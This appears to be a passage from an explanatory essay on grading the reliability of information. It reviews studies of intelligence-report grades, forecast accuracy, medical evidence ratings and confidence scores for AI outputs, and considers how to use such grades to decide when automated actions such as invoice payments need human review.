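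Samet tested those 100 pairs separately. Captains read that the enemy would attack one of two camps, saw a code for each report, and picked the likelier target. They chose the report with the better claim grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Most captains therefore gave more weight to the claim grade, but a sizeable minority of choices went to the report from the better source.

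Kelly and colleagues also describe a comparison in Samet's work between captains' choices and their probability estimates. A captain who picks C1 over A3 should also give C1 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or were ambiguous because the captain had given both codes the same probability. The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. Of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, Samet had excluded 12 for giving incoherent answers, so the true rate of inconsistency may be higher.

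Samet nevertheless describes individual captains as relatively consistent, and their average estimates hardly changed over the two weeks. Both findings can be right, because a captain can answer the same question the same way twice and still apply the code differently when the question changes. Consistency across questions probably matters more, because an agency's readers use the same grade for many different ones.

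Twenty-four of the 37 captains also said they could not judge source and claim independently. In another task, they estimated how often each source grade would occur with each claim grade, and 27 expected the two grades to be correlated.

More than 80% of them blamed problems with the code on the officers who used it, but Samet blamed the code itself and proposed replacing the two marks on each report with one number for the probability that it is true. Agencies would still keep a record of each source, perhaps a separate one for each type of information, to help manage collection. The proposal is similar to using measured error rates for AI, as some people want, although Samet warned that officers might find it very hard to assign probabilities that matched how often reports proved true.

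### When the two grades conflict

A two-part code is most useful when its parts disagree, as in the B5 for the invoice with a new bank account. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, tested whether readers interpret such codes less consistently than codes whose parts agree. In two small experiments with 57 people in total, analysts estimated how likely information with a given code was to be accurate, then estimated it again later for the same code. Their two estimates were closer together for codes whose parts agree, such as A1 and E5, than for codes whose parts disagree, such as A5 and E1.

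Kelly and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, suspected that the scoring had produced this result. The measure tended to show smaller errors for answers near 0 or 100, where people placed A1 and E5. They repeated the test with more people and a measure with a slight bias in the opposite direction.

The first new experiment had 74 analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from Britain. The second had 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes with no report attached and rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

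The earlier pattern disappeared in both experiments. People were most consistent on codes with a moderate mismatch, such as A3 or C1, though not every difference was statistically significant. The team found the same result when it rescored the 2023 data.

The fairest comparison uses only codes that people place near the middle of the scale, so that neither measure favours one code over another. In the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Readers may be somewhat less consistent when a code's letter and number conflict, as in A5 and E1, but the evidence is weak, and Kelly and colleagues call it inconclusive.

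In the experiments, which grade people relied on depended on the question they were asked. The analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, but rated A5 as more trustworthy. They showed no clear preference when asked how likely they were to use the information. The public also found A5 more trustworthy, but saw no clear difference in accuracy. A company that asks its clerks "Do you trust this payment?" may therefore get different decisions from one that asks "Is this payment correct?", even if the grades are identical.

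These results differ from the captains' strong preference for claim grades, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that the setting could explain the difference. Samet's captains were thinking about an attack on a camp, whereas people in the newer experiments saw only the codes. Analysts normally see a code beside a report, so the newer experiments may be a poor guide to how they work.

Analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, so working in intelligence did not seem to change how people combined the grades. But only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales, so officers who use the code every week might do better.

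Kelly and colleagues suggest comparing the code with schemes that leave readers less to work out by describing each combination of grades in words. One of these is Icard's nine-cell grid, which combines three kinds of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three kinds of content (true, indeterminate or false).

### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

Grading a finished piece of analysis takes more judgement than grading one claim. ODNI has a detailed rating scale for checking whether reports meet Directive 203, and a team in Melbourne tested whether different people would get the same results with it. The 15 raters had, or were studying for, research degrees in the arts or humanities, and all had marked essays before. In two hours of training, they discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the scale. Each then rated the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems over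 four working days, without discussing them.

The team measured agreement with the *intra-class correlation*, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
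| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

A single rater's score therefore depended more on who did the rating than on the report. Averages are steadier because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If the agreement for one rater is *r*, a standard formula predicts the agreement for the average of *k* raters:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to the measured values. ODNI's procedure also uses three people, but two agree on a rating and the third checks it, so the Melbourne figures may not apply to it exactly.

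A better scale can reduce the number of raters needed. The raters agreed very poorly on one criterion, the use of charts and other visual material. Without it, three raters reached 0.76, almost as high as six raters reached with the full scale.

Raters can agree on a rating that is wrong. Averaging removes individual quirks but keeps any mistake that all the raters make, and the raters thought the scale encouraged some such mistakes. They described giving credit for headings that separated facts from judgements, even when the report had separated them badly. A report that explained its probabilities wrongly could also score lower than one that did not explain them at all. This test did not examine whether highly graded reports prove right more often.

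Three raters may be affordable for an assessment that took an analyst a week. For an £840 invoice, having three people grade the claim would probably cost more than having one clerk check the payment, which is the check the grade is meant to avoid. Grades that need several human judgements therefore make sense only for outputs that are expensive to verify, or for testing a small sample of software-assigned grades.

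### Handing the grades to software

Software can read grades with complete consistency. A payment program that looks up B5 in a matrix finds "review" every time, regardless of the time of day or the wording of the question. Software can also assign grades consistently when they depend on a simple match between records. Before the program can run, somebody has to turn "usually reliable" into a condition such as "fewer than 3% errors", which exposes disagreements like those among the captains.

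But the program will apply a bad rule just as consistently. Suppose the invoice company had entered "pay" for E1. The program would pay all 865 of the E agent's proposals with a claim grade of 1. The ten wrong payments would cost £20,000, while reviewing all 865 proposals would cost £8,650. A group of clerks with different ideas about E1 would probably stop some of those payments. However, the company can correct the entry once and every later payment will follow the new rule, whereas the officers with the flow diagram went on making the same mistakes.

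A language model that assigns grades does not simply look up an answer. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 news websites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their home pages. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, whose staff rate news sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership. The models did not receive these criteria.

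Each model recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. The models were worse at recognising reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones, so a gate using these grades would have had a consistent political bias.

The models' ratings also differed for sites that a second rating organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, gave medium credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated these sites unreliable about three-quarters of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's ratings were more evenly divided. A company that changed AI suppliers could therefore get a different grade for the same site.

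In a smaller experiment, members of the public without expertise and agents built on Gemini followed the same procedure for choosing criteria and examining a site. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but struggled to identify the reliable ones, while the people's ratings had little or no relation to NewsGuard's.

Loru and colleagues then gave some models only the web address. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The models' results therefore came mostly from what they had learned about each site in training, or from the address itself. A source grade is supposed to reflect a record, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But the task offered only "reliable" and "unreliable", so a model that had never come across a site could not give it an F.

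All six models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may grade more accurately. The reliance on reputation is still a reason for caution with claim grades, because a model that recognises a respected source might give its claims higher grades, as Miron and colleagues' graders seem to have done. A company can easily test for this by having the model grade the same claims twice, once with the source's name removed, and counting how many grades change.

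## Whether graded judgements turn out to be right

Graders who agree with each other can all be wrong, so a gate also needs evidence that outputs with higher grades are correct more often. In intelligence work, the best such evidence concerns likelihood terms and comes from a division of the Canadian government whose director had kept unusually good records.

### What happened after 1,514 Canadian forecasts

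Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials. He gave his analysts a fixed set of likelihood terms and assigned each a number, from 10% for "very unlikely" to 90% for "almost certain". The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but readers saw only the words. Barnes was already tracking whether the forecasts came true when he met David Mandel, a psychologist who offered to do the statistics, as Mandel recalls in the Canadian magazine Policy Options.

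Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, began with 3,881 judgements from reports that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. About 2,300 of these were unconditional forecasts. Of those, 16% had no numerical probability because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might", and a fifth of the rest were too vague to tell whether they had come true. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained. Two outside experts decided what had happened in each case, and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged.

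The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Discrimination was also 94%, on the measure on which the container system scored 83%. Senior analysts scored 95% on that measure and junior analysts scored 91%.

Calibration was good too, with a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probability and how often events occurred. Most of the gap came from underconfidence, meaning that events the analysts considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to caution among people who have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. But the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply hedging.

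An underconfident grader makes a gate send too much to review. Mandel and Barnes worked out a correction that, for example, moved forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 25% to 10%. It cut the typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies to about 5 points. Without the correction, a gate with a 90% threshold would have held back every forecast marked 75%, although events in that group happened roughly nine times in ten.

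Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to design it, so it would probably work less well on new ones. The correction also turns 90% into 100%, because the division's scale had nothing in between. A gate would then pass those forecasts however high its threshold. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study how their own past forecasts turned out before making new ones more extreme.

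### Whether the questions were easy

Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had found political experts to be poor forecasters, doubted that the Canadian results were comparable with his. In their reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, whereas many of Tetlock's had looked five years ahead or more. The Canadian analysts also got almost perfect scores on more than half of their forecasts, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes had used experts who already knew the outcomes to class 55% of the questions as "harder", and Tetlock and Mellers ask what these questions were harder than.

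They also object that the usual scoring treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. An analyst who was wrong only once would score very well, even if that one mistake was missing the start of a world war. A gate has the same problem if it counts errors without weighting them by the harm they cause.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the research to 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013 by translating the likelihood terms into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts again underconfident. The reports' key judgements were as accurate as the forecasts overall. Forecasts at 5% or below and 95% or above, which should have been the easiest, discriminated less well than the others. These two results are evidence against the idea that the forecasts were accurate because the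 questions were easy. But they cannot show how hard the whole set was, because they compare Canadian forecasts only with one another.

The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, used language too imprecise to score. Counting each as 50% would still have left the full set much more accurate than guesswork, but a gate would have had to send them all to a person.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reanalysed the Canadian data and found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the likelihood terms. They recommend that agencies give readers numerical probabilities.

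### When 90% meant 57%

Other national security staff have done much worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials, from more than 40 countries, at four defence colleges. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time.

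The statements the officials rated as more likely were more often true. But the officials were so overconfident that 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering "50%" to every question. Using words such as "likely" instead of numbers made no meaningful difference.

Friedman presents the answers as a test of intuition, since people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Managers and often other experts had reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication, which may explain much of the contrast. Friedman also summarises studies of real American assessments, which are smaller and have mixed results. One found that 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. Another, of 99 forecasts, found overconfidence in some subjects and underconfidence in others.

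So a judgement that Barnes's analysts rated at 90% was almost certain to be right, while one that the surveyed officials rated at 90% was right little more than half the time. A gate that used the same threshold for both groups would be too strict with the analysts and far too lenient with the officials. The same could happen with two AI models.

### Nobody has published a test of Admiralty grades

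The Canadian studies tested likelihood terms, not Admiralty grades or confidence levels. No published study appears to have compared Admiralty grades with whether the graded reports turned out to be true. The American army studies measured only how officers assigned and read the grades. An agency may have made the comparison in secret.

Such a test need not be large. Suppose that 80% of B2 reports and 60% of C3 reports prove true. A comparison of about 80 reports with each grade would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding enough reports is harder for grades that officers rarely use. If only 2% of reports get a particular grade, the agency would need 4,000 reports to find 80 with that grade.

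The test would also have to use the grade each report received on arrival, because an officer who later raises a claim to 1 may already know that it is true. Someone would also have to check whether the reports with poor grades were true. Agencies have little reason to follow those up, so they may never learn that a report graded E5 was true.

### Medicine's grades and whether findings last

Medical researchers have tested a similar scheme. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the whole body of evidence on a question, such as how well a drug prevents strokes. Reviewers consider limitations such as risk of bias, conflicting results and trials too small to give a precise answer, then rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Writers of treatment guidelines use these ratings to decide how firmly to recommend a treatment.

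If the ratings work, new trials should rarely overturn a highly rated finding. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues tested an American version of the scheme in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015). They used 37 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials, to prepare 160 documents showing the evidence as it stood at earlier dates. Professional reviewers graded the evidence in each document, and the team checked whether the estimated treatment effect stayed stable as later trials arrived.

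The grades barely predicted whether findings would remain stable. Discrimination was between 56% and 58%, depending on the definition of "stable", and an uninformative grade would have scored 50%. Findings with a high grade were less stable than people who write and use such reviews expected, and findings with the lowest grades were much more stable than they expected.

All 37 reviews had eventually received a high grade for the outcome in question, so the test left out questions on which the evidence stayed weak. This may have made the lowest grades look too harsh, but it cannot explain why the high grades did worse than expected.

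In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024) took 150 Cochrane reviews of all grades and checked whether an update with new data changed the direction or statistical significance of the treatment's effect.

| Original grade | Reviews | No change after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

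The top grade was informative, but evidence graded "very low" held up as well as evidence graded "moderate". Discrimination is about 60% on these figures, not much better than in the 2015 test. Even so, a gate that accepted only high-grade findings would have accepted 19% of findings, and 7% of those would later have changed, compared with 25% of all findings. Dividing the rejected findings into three grades would not have improved the gate.

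The 93% is also uncertain, because it represents 27 reviews out of 29. The true share could be as low as 77%, about the same as for moderate evidence.

Counting limitations put the reviews in a more sensible order than the grades did. Findings stayed the same in 93% of cases with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. A company could try grading claims the same way, by counting the independent records that support a payment, but these differences are too small to show that counting is generally better.

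Neither test shows that the stable findings were true. If every trial of a drug has the same flaw, each new trial will confirm the same wrong answer.

### How much accuracy a few tiers throw away

The outcomes did not support the distinctions between the three lower GRADE ratings. A scale can also lose real knowledge by having too few tiers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss with 888,328 percentage forecasts that volunteers made about world politics in a tournament. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

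They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
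| Two bins, as with "we judge that" | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three bins, as with high, moderate and low | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven equal bins | 2% | 0.5% | 40% |
| The seven bands in Directive 203 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

*Superforecasters* were the most accurate 2% in each year of the tournament. They lost the most accuracy from rounding because coarse bins worsen the scores of confident, correct forecasts most. If a forecaster says 97% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 83% raises the score to 0.028, about 30 times as much. Directive 203 avoids most of this loss because its outer bands are narrow, and the midpoint of its "almost certain" band is about 97%.

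The forecasters gave percentages rather than words, so these figures apply to a reader who takes every term to mean the midpoint of its range. Readers who interpret "likely" differently could lose more. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, so they are weak evidence about longer-range judgements.

These results suggest that three tiers are too few for a good forecaster, and that seven well-placed ones lose little. Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many tiers each forecaster could use before extra precision stopped helping. The average superforecaster could use about 11. People who had received an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could use more tiers than others. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

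A gate for a single action needs only two tiers, as the work on rejection thresholds showed, but the boundary must be in the right place. The top American band, "almost certain", covers error rates from 1% to 5%, so it is not good enough for a company that can tolerate only one wrong payment in 200. A company that pays both £50 and £50,000 invoices needs several boundaries. It could store the original score with each output and let the software apply the right threshold for each payment. The letters would then be useful mainly as a summary for people.

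Extra digits do not improve a weak grader. If outputs scored 91% and 94% are wrong equally often, a threshold between them will send the 91% outputs to review for no benefit. A company can find this out only by counting how often outputs at each score are wrong.

### Why agencies rarely keep score

Most intelligence agencies do not count how often their judgements turn out to be right. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons, including that analysts seldom use numbers, nobody routinely records what happened, and agencies may fear the results. Riehle (2025), a former American intelligence analyst, writes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that ODNI's reviewers grade a sample of reports each year against every tradecraft standard in Directive 203 except accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to establish. Riehle also gives examples of agencies that tried to measure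 it.

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It classed 25 as proved correct, eight as not yet proved incorrect and three as wrong. The tally left out the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on South Korea, because the committee had forecast neither. The reviewers also admitted that they had worded some judgements vaguely enough to leave a wide margin of error.

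The CIA tried to calculate a "batting average" for its estimates in the 1950s. Abbot Smith, who later ran the office that wrote them, said, "I tried it, and it proved to be impossible." Some judgements were too vague to mark, and some concerned foreign governments whose decisions remained secret. A warning can also lead a government to prevent the event the analyst predicted, which makes a good forecast look wrong.

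Researchers have since found a way to score vaguely worded forecasts. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a method in which people estimate the probability that a published sentence implies, and impartial judges decide what happened. This can be used on old reports, but it takes a lot of work, and the scores depend on how those people read the sentences.

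AI outputs are often much easier to score. Software can save every output with its confidence score and the model's version before anyone knows the answer. For routine work, the answer often arrives within weeks, when a supplier disputes a payment or customs officers open a container. The company must still get definite claims from the model, as Barnes did from his analysts. "This invoice could be a problem" is too vague to mark right or wrong, so the model should instead output something like "this bank account belongs to the supplier, 97%".

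If nobody notices that the company has paid an invoice twice, the log will show the second payment as correct, so a clerk still has to check a random sample of entries. A model's forecast about a takeover or a foreign leader is as hard to score as an analyst's.

Even brief feedback can help. Friedman showed some of the surveyed officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They spent about two minutes on it and were significantly less overconfident than colleagues who had not seen it.

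Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies without a record of outcomes tend to learn only to avoid their last mistake. They issue more warnings after a missed attack and fewer after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. A company that raises its threshold after one expensive fraud is doing the same thing. With a log of outcomes, it could see which kinds of invoice cause most of the errors.

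## Whether AI outputs can be scored well enough to act on

A company can test a confidence score against a log of outcomes, but it first needs a way to produce the score. A language model generates its answer one token at a time and doesn't calculate the probability that the finished answer is correct. Developers estimate that probability in several ways, and the method they choose greatly affects how many answers a gate can let through.

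### Where the number comes from

Suppose a model reads a container's shipping papers and answers "frozen prawns". The score that takes the least computation uses *token probabilities*. A token is a word or part of a word, and before writing each one, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If "frozen" had a probability of 0.9 and "prawns" 0.4, the usual score is their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. This measures how predictable the wording was. "Prawns" may have had a probability of only 0.4 because "shrimp" would have been an equally good answer.

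*Stated confidence* is a still simpler method, in which the prompt asks the model to write its confidence as a number next to its answer. A *model judge* is a model (often the same one) that sees the question and answer in a separate step and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

A *trained classifier* learns from past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A text-only classifier works from the papers, the question and the answer. An internal-state classifier instead uses the *hidden state*, the list of numbers inside the model after it has processed the question and its own answer. It multiplies each number *h* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

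*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

A company can also ask the same question several times and count matching answers, which raises separate problems about what agreement proves.

| Score | Needs marked past answers? | Works on a closed commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | Only if the supplier provides them |
| Stated confidence | No | Yes |
| Model judge | No | Yes |
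| Text-only classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-state classifier | Yes | No, except for the developer |

Model suppliers provide less access to token probabilities than they used to. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro, leaving OpenAI's GPT as the only one of the three families that still does.

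### One small model and 10,705 answers

Alves and Vermeersch compared all these scores on one model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage, and a few came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Software marked an answer correct if it contained or closely matched a reference answer. The classifiers learned from about 75,000 marked answers, and the test used 10,705 others, of which 81% were correct.

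For each score, the researchers looked for the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping those answers at a target accuracy. They also included Laya, a ready-made model that returns a probability without writing any text. The three right-hand columns show coverage.

| Score | Discrimination | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-state classifier | 88% | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
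| Text-only classifier (best at each target) | 80% | 75.2% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 80% | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 74% | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Model judge | 72% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the internal-state classifier and a 95% target, a reviewer would see 38% of the answers, and 43% of those would be wrong. With the best text-only classifier, the reviewer would see 77% of the answers, and 24% of those would be wrong. That is barely above the 19% error rate across all answers, so the text-only gate would do little to direct the reviewer to the wrong ones.

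The discrimination column shows little of this difference because discrimination averages over all thresholds, while a strict accuracy target depends only on the answers with the highest scores. Every score except the internal-state classifier's had too many wrong answers near the top. A company choosing between scores should therefore compare coverage at the accuracy it needs.

Small choices in how to calculate a score also mattered. The token-probability score reached 80% discrimination only when it averaged over the answer alone. Averaging over everything the model wrote, including formatting and an explanatory sentence, cut that to 64%.

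Alves and Vermeersch chose these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage, so they repeated the measurement with thresholds chosen on nine-tenths of the answers and tested on the rest. The internal-state classifier's coverage at the 95% target hardly changed (61.9%), but one text-only classifier with its threshold set for 97% accuracy was only 94.2% accurate, so its error rate was nearly double the intended 3%.

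Even 62% coverage at a 95% target is of limited use, because that target makes sense only if a mistake costs at most 20 times as much as a review. A review costs the invoice company £10 and a mistake costs it £2,000, so it needs a 99.5% target. The highest target Alves and Vermeersch tested was 97%, and coverage had already fallen to 38% there.

### Why a calibrated score let nothing through

Stated confidence tied for the best calibration in the test. Its scores typically differed from the share of correct answers by 7 percentage points, compared with 22 for the internal-state classifier. But it was the worst score for deciding which outputs to act on, and a buyer who looked only at calibration could have picked it.

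The Brier score shows what went wrong, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers, so it is the same however the answers are scored. *Resolution* measures discrimination. It is the squared difference between the accuracy of each group of answers with the same score and the overall accuracy, averaged over all the answers. For the 100 containers, where groups scored at 95%, 70% and 20% were right exactly that often, resolution is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.5², or 0.075. For the forecaster who wrote "70%" on every container, it is zero.

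| Score | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-state classifier | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Token probabilities | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Model judge | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Gemma behaved much like that forecaster. Its stated confidence took only eight values, and almost every answer got the same one. That value happened to be close to the model's overall accuracy, so calibration looked excellent. But a threshold of 0.5 would have passed 91% of the wrong answers, and even the answers with the highest stated confidence were right less than 90% of the time. No threshold could have met any of the three targets.

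The internal-state classifier had the opposite fault. It ranked answers well but scored them too low, partly because each training question had only one reference answer, so the software sometimes marked a good answer wrong. *Platt scaling*, a formula with two adjustable numbers, adjusts the scores to match the observed accuracy without changing their order. It cut the classifier's gap between scores and accuracy from 22 points to less than one, but barely improved the stated-confidence scores.

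### The same classifier on unfamiliar questions

Alves and Vermeersch then tested the same methods, without retraining, on 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including biomedical abstracts, film plots and school textbooks. Gemma got 65% of these right. The internal-state classifier still ranked answers fairly well, with discrimination of 83%, but its coverage at the 95% target fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. No other score had coverage above 0.4%.

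Some of this fall was unavoidable. By Kotte's formula, even a perfect score would have to hold back 15% of the original answers and 32% of the new ones to meet the target. An imperfect score has to hold back more than that, since it has more wrong answers to keep out. The scores themselves also shifted on the new questions, and the data do not show how much each effect contributed.

The 20.7% is also a best case, because the researchers chose a new threshold using marked answers from the new datasets. A company that kept its old threshold would not have known that its accepted answers had become less accurate. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 95% to 88% overall, and to 75% on one dataset. So a company might be able to use another organization's classifier, but it should set the threshold with marked answers from its own work.

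A test of one small model is limited evidence. SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the test answers, and its task, finding a phrase in a passage, is easy by current standards. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers, the model judge scored 66% on discrimination and the internal-state classifier scored 62%, but the sample is too small to show which is better. The judge and the stated confidence both came from Gemma itself, so their failure shows little about how well a large model can judge. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, a consultancy that sells AI services, and they have not published their code.

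### Stated confidence from larger models

Large models can be much better at stating their confidence, but not all are. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, and a person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

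Opus 4.6 used the whole range of the scale, and answers with higher scores were more often correct. The questions may have made this easier than ordinary work would. A quarter of them were unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can tell such questions from simple arithmetic without much insight into its own mistakes.

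*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a more realistic test. Six leading models acted as agents, searching a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held only the documents that contained the answer in the "clean" version, and many others too in the "buried" version.

The published figures show what a gate at 90% stated confidence would have done with two of these models:

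| Model and folder | Answers passed | Correct among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, clean | 97 of 123 | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5, buried | 81 of 122 | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 123 of 123 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 118 of 123 | 81% |

For Fable 5 with clean folders, stated confidence alone would have given 79% coverage at about 95% accuracy, while Gemma's gave no coverage. This is the best sign that the small-model result does not apply to every large model. But Fable 5 was already right 89% of the time before any filtering, and the true accuracy of the answers that passed could easily be below 90%. Adding irrelevant documents also more than doubled the error rate at the same threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. A 99% threshold might sort its answers better, but the published confidence groups are too broad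 to tell.

Checking whether GPT-5.6 Sol had used up its search allowance would have worked better. In the buried version, it ran out 20% of the time and still had to give an answer. It got 44% of those answers right, compared with 88% of the rest. A gate could have held back every answer produced after the allowance ran out without using a confidence score.

Sánchez, the paper's only author, works for the company Toryx and acknowledges that the marking software rejected some correct answers because their dates or amounts were in an unlisted form. In the original marking, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but the share fell to about half in a provisional re-marking. The models are therefore probably somewhat less overconfident than the table suggests.

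Hsiao found a similar change between generations when models act as judges. When newer GPT models rated summaries, their stated confidence tracked expert opinion more robustly than a score based on token probabilities, which reverses the usual advice. This required a prompt that warned the judge about past overconfidence and made it argue both sides before deciding. The prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration gap from 8.9 to 3.8 points in a test of factual accuracy, but older models became less accurate when given the same instructions. Hsiao excluded tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, so the result may not apply to them.

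None of these studies tested an internal-state classifier on a leading 2026 model, because outsiders can't access those models' internal states. The developers could test whether such a classifier still beats stated confidence on these models, or whether its advantage has shrunk as models got better at describing their own uncertainty. The studies also don't report what share of answers a gate could let through while meeting an accuracy target, with the threshold tested on new answers, which is what a company designing a gate would most want to know.

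### Scoring an agent's next action

An agent's output may be a command or a payment, and by the time anyone notices a mistake, the action has happened. A gate needs a score before the action runs. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) get one by running a small open model alongside a closed agent. The small model reads the same request and tool descriptions as the agent, along with the agent's proposed action, and the score is computed from the small model's token probabilities. Scoring typically takes about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds because the small model only has to read.

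One version asks the small model whether the action is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Another uses the probability of the values in the action, such as an amount or an account number. A refinement subtracts what the small model would have expected without seeing the request:

score = log P(value, given the request) − log P(value, without the request)

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the currency "GBP" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the invoice. It scores zero because the invoice doesn't make it more likely. An account number with a probability of 0.6 given the invoice and 0.001 without it scores log 600, or about 6.4. A mistyped account number would have a tiny probability in both cases and score close to zero.

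These versions catch different mistakes. On tasks where the request lacked information the action required, the yes-or-no question was close to guessing (52% discrimination). The probability of the values did a little better at 57%, and a trained combination of the two reached 70%. Zhao and colleagues recommend a combination when the company can't predict what kind of mistake to expect.

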